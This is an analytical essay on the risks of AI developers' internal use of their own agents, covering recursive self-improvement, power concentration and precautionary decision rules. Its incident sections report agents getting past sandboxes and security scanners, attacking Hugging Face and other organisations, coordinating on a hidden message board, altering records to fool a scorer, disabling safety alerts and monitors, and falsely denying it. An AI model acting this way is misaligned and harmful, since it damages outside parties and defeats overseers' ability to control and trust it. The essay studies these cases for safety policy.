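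Researchers still disagree about how likely models are to scheme in ordinary use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate for high-stakes situations from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither rating suggests that Anthropic thinks its agents are secretly working against it.

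However, a clean audit before internal use provides only limited reassurance. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a model could behave well in tests without hiding anything. It might consider an ambitious strategy, such as starting unauthorised copies of itself, only once it was clearly in the real world with much more computing power within reach. An audit that never created that situation could miss the behaviour. Redwood presents this as a possibility, but it is consistent with the misbehaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI discovered only in internal use.

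### Power through a hidden lead

The other scenario from Stix and colleagues could happen even if the AI behaves as intended. A company uses its internal models to get far ahead of everyone else, and the few people who control those models gain economic or political power that outsiders don't notice and can't check. In the extreme case, they could use the models to help stage a coup.

Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse or talk to a journalist. The people in charge of an AI company could have agents do some of the work instead, especially if they can change what the agents refuse to do. They would still need a large enough lead in AI, enough secrecy and a way to turn that lead into power over other people.

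Some developers already have such a lead. Axios reports that Anthropic has an internal "Model 2" that appears more powerful than Mythos and that the company doesn't plan to release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November study found two more unreleased models, which finished training after Model 2. But Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and METR reported on the others, so the lead wasn't completely hidden.

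Turning a technical lead into power is much harder than gaining the lead, because a company with the best hacking or research model still has to deal with governments, courts, rivals and its own staff. But faster progress would make the lead more valuable. If AI improves twice as fast, a six-month lead is equivalent to a year's lead at the old rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that a sudden acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in power.

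Secrecy can hurt people even when nobody is planning to seize power. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce convincing fake photographs of anything. People can learn to distrust such photographs if they know the generator exists, but otherwise they may believe them.

### How a fault could pass to the next model

An agent's most lasting effects may come through the models it helps to build:

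1. A company uses its current model to write training data, grade answers and edit code for the next model.
2. A fault in the current model affects some of this work.
3. The next model learns from that work and picks up a version of the same fault.
4. Since the next model is also more capable, the company gives it a larger share of the work on its own successor.

Suppose that the current model grades programming answers during the next model's training, and gives too much credit to programs that recognise a test and produce the expected output without solving the problem. The next model learns to write such programs because they earn rewards. When it becomes the grader, it is likely to give them at least as much credit. This can happen without any model planning it, and each model may do well on tests that its predecessor graded.

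Deliberately passing on a hidden aim is much harder. The current model would have to know which data or rewards would give its successor that aim and make the aim survive further training. Human researchers can't yet do this reliably with the aims they want models to have. Sabotaging safety research would be easier, because the agent would only have to do slightly worse work in a field where many experiments fail anyway.

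*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that greater automation could compromise AI development in ways that are hard to notice and costly to reverse. For example, if a company discovers an old fault in its training data after three generations of models, it may have to retrain all three. Some of those models may already have done months of work on other systems.

At the same time, people can come to understand the code less well. If Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 but spend the same total time reading it, they spend one-eighth as much time on each line, on average.

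Improvements can also pass from one model to the next. A more capable model may find mistakes that people and earlier models missed, and better grading should produce a better successor. This is more likely if the company keeps some checks independent of its current model, such as having people grade a random sample of answers or using a grader from another model family.

### Why a feedback loop need not mean unlimited acceleration

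A fault can pass from one model to the next even if progress is slow. The idea that AI progress will accelerate without limit is a separate and much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues, a group made up mostly of economists, distinguish three concepts that people often run together:

- **Feedback loop:** a system's output becomes an input to the same system later. Most technologies have some feedback of this kind.
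- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up, even if the company gets no additional researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. This is a mathematical limit in a model of growth, which real systems could not literally reach.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee one, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than automated researchers get better at finding them.

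Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The strength of the loop is

E = d + (c × r)

Here, *d* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new improvements, *c* is the effect of better algorithms on a model's capabilities, and *r* is the effect of a more capable model on the rate of discovery. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if E is greater than 1.

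Suppose that algorithms become 10 times as efficient while the company's staff and computing power stay the same. If E is 0.5, the absolute gain in efficiency each year becomes about 3.2 times as large. But efficiency is already 10 times as high, so its percentage growth rate falls to about a third of what it was. If E is 1.2, the absolute gain becomes about 16 times as large and the growth rate rises to 1.6 times what it was. AI helps with AI research in both cases, but progress accelerates by itself only in the second.

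To compare this with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and they estimate how much algorithmic improvements raise ECI scores. With these numbers, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain in ECI increases research effort by at least 15%.

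They estimate that the actual increase is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported being about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview. Sixteen successive increases of 9%, one for each point, give roughly that fourfold gain, whereas increases of 15% would give more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold.

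The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. In the same formula, this lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if research effort has been growing ninefold a year and algorithmic efficiency only threefold, the threshold rises to about 31%. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it is weak evidence about whether AI companies are above the threshold.

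Even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient would cut total computing needs from 100 units to 55, and making it free would cut them only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and think AI is very likely to help with some parts of training more than others. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could also slow progress.

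*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar model that includes the delay before a more capable AI system makes research more productive. A company has to finish training the system, connect it to its tools and learn how to use it. Because of this delay, the feedback could be strong enough to accelerate progress for some time before anyone sees the acceleration in the results.

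### Evidence that progress has already sped up

The best evidence on acceleration comes from Anthropic, so it may not apply to other developers. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to double the speed of progress. In its August risk report, the company again said that its models had not reached the threshold, but it also reported signs of acceleration.

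METR's November study suggests the opposite. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express gives a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR also saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

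These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's earlier statements. METR had access to data up to October and to models that Anthropic finished after July, and its estimate covers only tasks that are easy to score. Anthropic's position has also changed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

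Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She adds that, if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a twofold speed-up doesn't show whether acceleration will compound, since AI could double the rate of progress once and then hit a bottleneck.

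Productivity reports don't settle this either. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A 12-fold gain would average 15% per ECI point if the model scored about 18 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or only two points higher than Opus 4.8. The new model's lead is probably larger, which would put the average return below the 15% threshold even if the staff estimates were accurate. Informal polls and interviews can't establish that they are. The return on the latest improvements could be higher than the average.

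Outsiders have reason to worry about a twofold speed-up even if it never becomes self-sustaining. In its May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If a company takes half as long to produce each new model, its staff and outside evaluators have half as long to find a fault before the model starts work on its successor. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the company probably finished training two new models in that time.

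## What incidents in 2026 showed about internal use and testing

In spring 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Around 20 May, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. While using the model, staff saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught, and the company withdrew access. Of the faults that developers found through internal use and disclosed in 2026, this one has the fullest public account.

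### The long-running model

OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI gives two examples.

One incident occurred during an internal OpenAI evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for the last part of training. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's workplace chat, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and opened a public submission.

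OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating. So an unreleased OpenAI model's research reached a competitor's model without anyone at OpenAI deciding to share it. The idea was harmless and apparently useful, but closing the submission couldn't undo the disclosure, and the same would be true if it had revealed a valuable trade secret.

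In the other example, someone asked the model to solve a problem. It found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and tried to retrieve those solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way around the scanner. It openly described this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

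After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal deployment. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause them and alert the user, and it gave users a better view of what the model had done.

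OpenAI then re-ran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, without giving a figure, and that everything they missed was low-severity. That label seems too mild for one of the missed cases, in which the model's commands kept hanging and it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. It failed only because that command timed out too. In another case, it tried to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason.

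OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks up to 20 July. It published its account that day, so the public learned about the problem only after the model was back in use.

### Whether staff got access too early

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A developer should therefore start with limited use, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong, and use what it learns to improve its tests before giving more people access. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview supports this. Learning this way also did little harm in OpenAI's case, as far as anyone knows.

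The same facts also support the view that OpenAI gave staff access before it had done enough testing. A model designed to work for days should be tested on tasks that last for days, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations made for shorter tasks can miss problems in longer ones. The GitHub post happened during an evaluation of research ability, without anyone relying on the model for everyday work. A safety test with a similarly long task might also have brought out the behaviour.

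OpenAI was also more successful at limiting who could use the model than at limiting what the model could reach. Restricting use to a small group offers little protection if the model can access the public internet.

OpenAI is probably right that internal use will always reveal something new, but its account doesn't show that these faults could only have been found that way. The new evaluations depended on failures that had already happened. However, monitoring whole sessions is a fairly obvious precaution for a model that works unattended for days, and OpenAI could have had that monitor running before anyone got access.

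### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

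Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, only a few staff used it and the company never intended to release it. It was probably not the long-running model, since OpenAI began training it only in May or June. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Both models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, because the test was meant to measure everything they could do.

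OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a message board in a software service that the agents shared. About 1,200 agents eventually joined and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

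Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had got them in the intended way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got the flags, so most of them could have submitted the flags they already had.

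The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at a third company that OpenAI doesn't name. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

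OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes several agents that recognised the attack as unethical and left. Another had doubts about causing unauthorised harm, but carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to proceed. Some agents tried to alter the records of their own work, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people. This was deception, but it was aimed at passing a test and doesn't establish that the agents had any longer-term aim.

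METR had concluded in the spring that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The July attack came close to being one. People had launched the evaluations, but nobody had approved the agents' joint project, and OpenAI didn't notice the new message board for 11 days.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported:

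- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and instances of forbidden internet access, during the period when the main model was in training.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after agents had overloaded the shared service and brought it down, staff found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

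The agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. One team's discovery in May therefore didn't help another team in July. This is an ordinary organisational failure and probably easier to fix than the model's behaviour.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led the company to connect the break-in to its own agents the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the first break-in. It stopped the evaluation, locked away the main model's weights and later paused some of its training.

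By July, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with knowledge of this attack, so the claim may overstate how well the monitoring would detect an unexpected one.

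OpenAI also found that using the instructions and controls from its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. They would have done less damage, but a single agent had been enough to start the message board, so a lower rate of misbehaviour is only a partial defence when agents can recruit one another.

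Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the events during training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the explanation of why staff missed the warnings comes from OpenAI alone. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

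### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all such evaluations that day, and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified, or tried to notify, the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

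Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, so none of them had to break out of those environments. They attacked real systems with basic techniques, mostly believing that those systems were part of the exercise.

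The three models behaved differently when there were signs that the targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database, reaching several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further in. Early on, the model had noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that this was still a simulation.
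- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it found out. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, since a careful human tester who realised the target was a real company would have stopped and called someone. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short too. It is cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models behaved best, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence of a trend.

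The breaches happened in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. With that many runs, even very rare failures can harm several organisations. The models had their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring, and the rate depends heavily on that setup. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all of this behaviour.

### Problems during training and everyday work

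On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. All six came from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Most were less serious than the July attack, but some involved concealment. Several copies of a model in training wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user, and often followed them. Another model used an access key it had found exposed online, then made up the figures it couldn't find.

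Models also uploaded files to the public internet without permission. In one case from April, a group of agents was having trouble sharing files, so one put the files online and gave the others a link. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates another upload to October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered several of the six cases on 25 May, which means it took 114 days to disclose them. The Indian Express adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

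OpenAI's containment failure of 20 September, which led to its 11-day pause, also happened during training. Two cases from October matter more for ordinary internal use because the agents were doing routine coding work. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

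*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI published these cases on 20 October and named no outside party as affected. OpenAI didn't yet know whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to avoid monitoring. Eagerness plausibly explains why they turned off the alerts, since that was one way to stop messages. It doesn't explain the false denial, although a model can be wrong about what it has just done. In either case, the agents had permission to change the software meant to monitor them, which Stix and colleagues had raised only as a possibility in 2025.

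### What the incidents prove

The table separates ordinary internal use from evaluation and training, and gives the longest known delay where a row covers several events.

| Case | Had the company released the model? | What the model was doing | Effect on outsiders | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | No | Limited internal use; the GitHub post came during an evaluation | Contest entrants reused its idea | Several weeks or more |
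| Hugging Face attack | No for the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale | Evaluation | Break-ins at Hugging Face and a Modal customer's application; misuse of an account elsewhere | 10 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No for one model; the other two also have released versions | Evaluation | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious code on 15 systems | Three to four months |
| OpenAI's six September reports | Several were unreleased | Training or evaluation | Unauthorised use of an access key; files posted online | About 11 months |
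| OpenAI's October cases | Yes for Astra | Everyday coding | None reported | 14 and 17 days |

The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before any release checks apply to it. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest example, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model and so might never have reviewed it for release.

The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence that everyday internal use is dangerous. The worst damage happened in cybersecurity tests, where developers had told models to carry out attacks and had turned safeguards off. An agent that fixes bugs for an engineer has a different task and usually more monitoring. A company that used these incidents to estimate the risk from its coding agents would probably overestimate it.

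Testing should be treated as part of the same problem as other internal use. Developers run tests like these partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so tests meant to protect the public harmed Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude attacked. A rule that covered only useful work inside the company would not have applied to either case. Testing a model with its safeguards off also requires stronger containment than using it at work, yet OpenAI's evaluations in July had less monitoring than its coding agents.

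None of the incidents was catastrophic. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the reported damage appears to be far below the thresholds in the state laws. The harm was limited partly because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Agents with the same access to Hugging Face's systems and a more harmful aim could have done much more damage.

The incidents also can't be used to tell how often agents misbehave. OpenAI warned that its September reports described individual cases and didn't indicate a rate. Outsiders mostly know about the cases that companies found and chose to publish, so a developer with no reported incidents may have safer agents or may not have looked. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, months after the earliest one.

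How soon outsiders hear about an incident can depend on how the company classifies it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, but regarded its agents' activity on a public wiki as another example of misalignment that it had already documented in its research. OpenAI said that misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways in 2026, and that it was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

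## Whether precaution should apply when internal autonomy is granted

The known harm to outsiders in 2026 was far from catastrophic, so it can't justify much precaution by itself. The case for earlier checks depends on what agents with similar permissions might do next. Written out in premises, the argument is:

1. An agent with wide permissions inside its developer could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse.
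2. Nobody knows how likely such harm is, even roughly.
3. People outside the company would bear most of the harm, and they haven't agreed to the risk.
4. Checking an agent before it gets access costs less than repairing the harm afterwards.
5. Developers should therefore check agents before granting them autonomy.

The premise about severity requires only that such harm be a serious possibility. Hopster, a philosopher who writes on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree, despite their other disputes, that a threat must be realistic and not far-fetched. An agent breaking into other companies' systems is a realistic threat, since it has happened. A small group using agents to seize power is much more speculative, so it is a weaker basis for precaution.

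Anthropic's published breach rate comes from hacking tests with the usual filters off, so it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of a breach in everyday work, and a worse one for estimating the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

METR objects that developers who build models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. A company can inform the public by publishing what its models can do and how it contains them. Consent is harder to get because nobody can ask millions of people for it, so in practice a government would have to decide on their behalf. Kwon and Casper add that public scrutiny holds companies accountable after release, since they often fix problems once people can see them, but internal use has no equivalent check.

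The premise about cost is the weakest. The company is certain to pay for the check but will probably never have to repair a disaster, so comparing the two costs directly makes the check look better than it is. A fair comparison has to include how likely the failure is and how often the check would prevent it.

### When a delay pays for itself

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer is considering a 14-day check before it gives a new agent to its staff. Each day of delay costs $20 million, so the whole check costs $280 million. A serious failure would cost $100 billion, and the check would prevent 40% of such failures. For society, the check is worth its cost if

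failure probability × 40% × $100 billion > $280 million

This holds when the probability of failure is above 0.7%.

Now suppose the company would bear only 5% of the loss, because it might go bankrupt long before compensating everyone and many victims might never prove their case. Its own loss would be $5 billion, so the check would be worth its cost to the company only if the probability is above 14%.

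If the true probability is 3%, the check prevents an expected loss of $1.2 billion, more than four times its cost. But it saves the company only $60 million, so a company that considers only its own losses will skip it. This gap is the best reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays in 2026, which suggests they expect to bear more than 5% of the loss, think the risk is high, or care about other people's losses.

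The result depends heavily on how good the check is and how long it takes:

| Assumptions | Pays for society above | Pays for the company above |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, prevents 40% of failures | 0.7% | 14% |
| 14 days, prevents 10% | 2.8% | 56% |
| 1 day, prevents 10% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 14 days, prevents 40%, but a failure costs only $10 billion | 7% | Never |

A short check can be worth doing even if it misses most failures. In this example, the other 13 days cost $260 million and prevent a further 30% of failures, so they are worth adding for society if the probability of a failure is above about 0.9%. Developers should therefore start with the short check and make it longer only if the extra days find more problems.

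In the same example, a 14-day delay would never be worth it if a failure would cost $500 million, because the check could save at most $200 million. The incidents of 2026 did relatively little damage, so they support a long check only if they are evidence that something much worse could happen.

Outsiders may also lose from the delay, for example if the agent would have fixed a flaw in widely used software two weeks earlier. If such losses doubled the total cost of the delay to $560 million, society's threshold would rise to 1.4%, while the company's would stay at 14%.

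### When nobody can defend a probability

Suppose one expert puts the probability of failure at 0.3% and another at 3%. In the example, society should skip the 14-day check if the first expert is right and require it if the second is. With today's evidence, neither could show that the other was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes this situation, which decision theorists call uncertainty, from ignorance, when people can't list the possible outcomes. Internal agents involve some ignorance as well as uncertainty. Few people, for example, would have listed a secret message board among the possible results of a hacking test.

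Maximin is one rule that needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, it is far too cautious. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing on climate change, therefore restricts precaution of this kind to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable. According to the encyclopedia, his later version also requires the threat to be realistic.

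Internal agents arguably meet Gardiner's conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether they meet his condition that people care little about the gains they forgo depends on what those gains are. Giving up two weeks of faster research is a small sacrifice compared with a catastrophe, but never letting agents run experiments would be a much larger one. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short delay far better than a ban.

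Maximin also has a surprising result in the illustrative example. The table gives the total cost in billions of dollars.

| | A failure the check would catch | A failure it would miss | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 0.28 | 100.28 | 0.28 |
| Don't check | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The worst outcome is a loss of $100.28 billion with the check and $100 billion without it. Taken literally, maximin favours skipping the check, because an imperfect check leaves the disaster possible and adds the cost of the delay. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists among Gardiner's conditions that the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe, and no test of an AI model is certain to do that.

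Withholding a permission fits the precautionary principle better than granting it because an agent tested well. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack another company, however badly it behaves, as long as its containment holds. Containment can fail, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs more than once in 2026, but a developer still has better reason to rely on a missing connection than on a good test score.

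A different rule, minimax regret, does favour the check. Under this rule, you pick the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse you do than if you had made the best choice in hindsight. The company's maximum regret is $99.72 billion if it skips the check and $0.28 billion if it does the check. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Clarke showed that this rule can support precautions that might not work, provided the expected damage without them is large enough.

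So two respectable rules for deciding without probabilities give opposite answers in the same case. Steel regards such conflicts as a serious problem for anyone who equates the precautionary principle with both rules. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, concludes that no single rule captures precaution and instead describes a handful of separate practices used in navigation. That seems closer to what developers need, which is a mixture of tests, sandboxes, monitoring and limits on permissions.

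Steel still thinks the principle can be unified. His version has three parts:

- **Uncertainty is no excuse.** People should not use a way of making decisions that stalls whenever the science is uncertain. A developer couldn't wait for a reliable estimate of the risk before it did anything about it.
- **Three blanks to fill in.** Each use of the principle specifies how bad the harm is, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution follows.
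- **Proportionality.** The precaution should match the threat. The same version of the principle must not also count against the precaution, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the cheapest.

A precautionary rule for internal agents could require the developer to contain and test an agent before granting it a permission if misuse could have severe, hard-to-reverse results and either similar agents have misused that permission or credible tests show that they might. The effort each precaution takes also matters a great deal. If staff can do their work just as well with an agent that has no internet access, withholding access takes less effort than two weeks of tests and is probably safer.

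The encyclopedia describes two more ideas that favour gradual grants. The economist Alan Randall argues that a precaution should face a lower standard of proof if it is likely to produce new evidence as well as protection. Limited use does both, which helps to explain why OpenAI came to favour it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a reversible option open has value in itself when people expect to learn more later. A developer that withholds internet access now can still grant it next week, but it can't undo an agent's attack on someone else's server. This is a reason to wait even for people who aren't especially averse to risk, but only if somebody uses the delay to learn something, for example by testing the agent.

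Precaution also affects who has to find the evidence. If outsiders must prove that an agent is dangerous, the developer has a reason to avoid investigating thoroughly. The developer has a reason to investigate if it must instead show, to some reasonable standard, that the agent is safe enough. The encyclopedia attributes this point to Alessandra Arcuri, who would have both sides share the burden of proof, with opponents providing at least some evidence of serious harm. For internal agents, the developer should carry most of the burden because outsiders can't test a model they can't access.

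### Where the check should go

The word "before" leaves a lot open. A company could check a model at four points, and each would catch different problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Poor security for the weights; leaky training environments; plans for a model the company couldn't control | Behaviour nobody predicted, since there is no model to test |
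| Before first staff access | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that show up in tests | Behaviour that appears only in real work or very long tasks; harm during training |
| Before each wider grant of permissions | Problems seen in limited use; new access that the monitoring doesn't cover | Access an agent gets by exploiting a weakness; changes to the model between grants |
| Before release | Many kinds of misuse by customers; faults in the public version | Harm the model has already done; models the company never releases |

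Before training, a developer has only forecasts of what a model will do. METR wants developers to use them anyway, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. A company may be able to forecast that its next model will be a strong hacker, but it is much less likely to foresee that the model will post its results on GitHub. Still, a check before training is the only one of the four that comes before the company has weights to steal, and it can also prevent some of the harm that agents cause during training.

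A check before staff first get access to a model is the earliest that can test the model itself. METR's minimum is to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. The word "widespread" is sensible because somebody has to use the model to test it, but it leaves a gap because a few testers can run thousands of agents.

Checks before a company widens an agent's access are probably the most useful, because by then the company has seen how the agent behaves with less access. They also add to the earlier check. If the first check catches 40% of failures and the second catches 40% of the rest, together they catch 64%. This assumes the two checks are independent, which is doubtful if the same team runs the same tests twice. Evidence from limited use is different enough from the first tests to add much more than repeating them would.

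Giving agents access during training or testing should also count as granting autonomy. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to establish before the July attack on Hugging Face whether agents with their safeguards off could reach the internet through software the agents shared.

Release checks remain necessary, since millions of customers will try things that no employee would.

### What other fields require before sale

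Regulators in some other fields control dangerous products long before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues reviewed US rules for seven kinds of product, including reactors, aircraft and drugs. They focused on three whose dangers seemed most like those of AI because the harm could spread fast, reach many people and be hard to undo.

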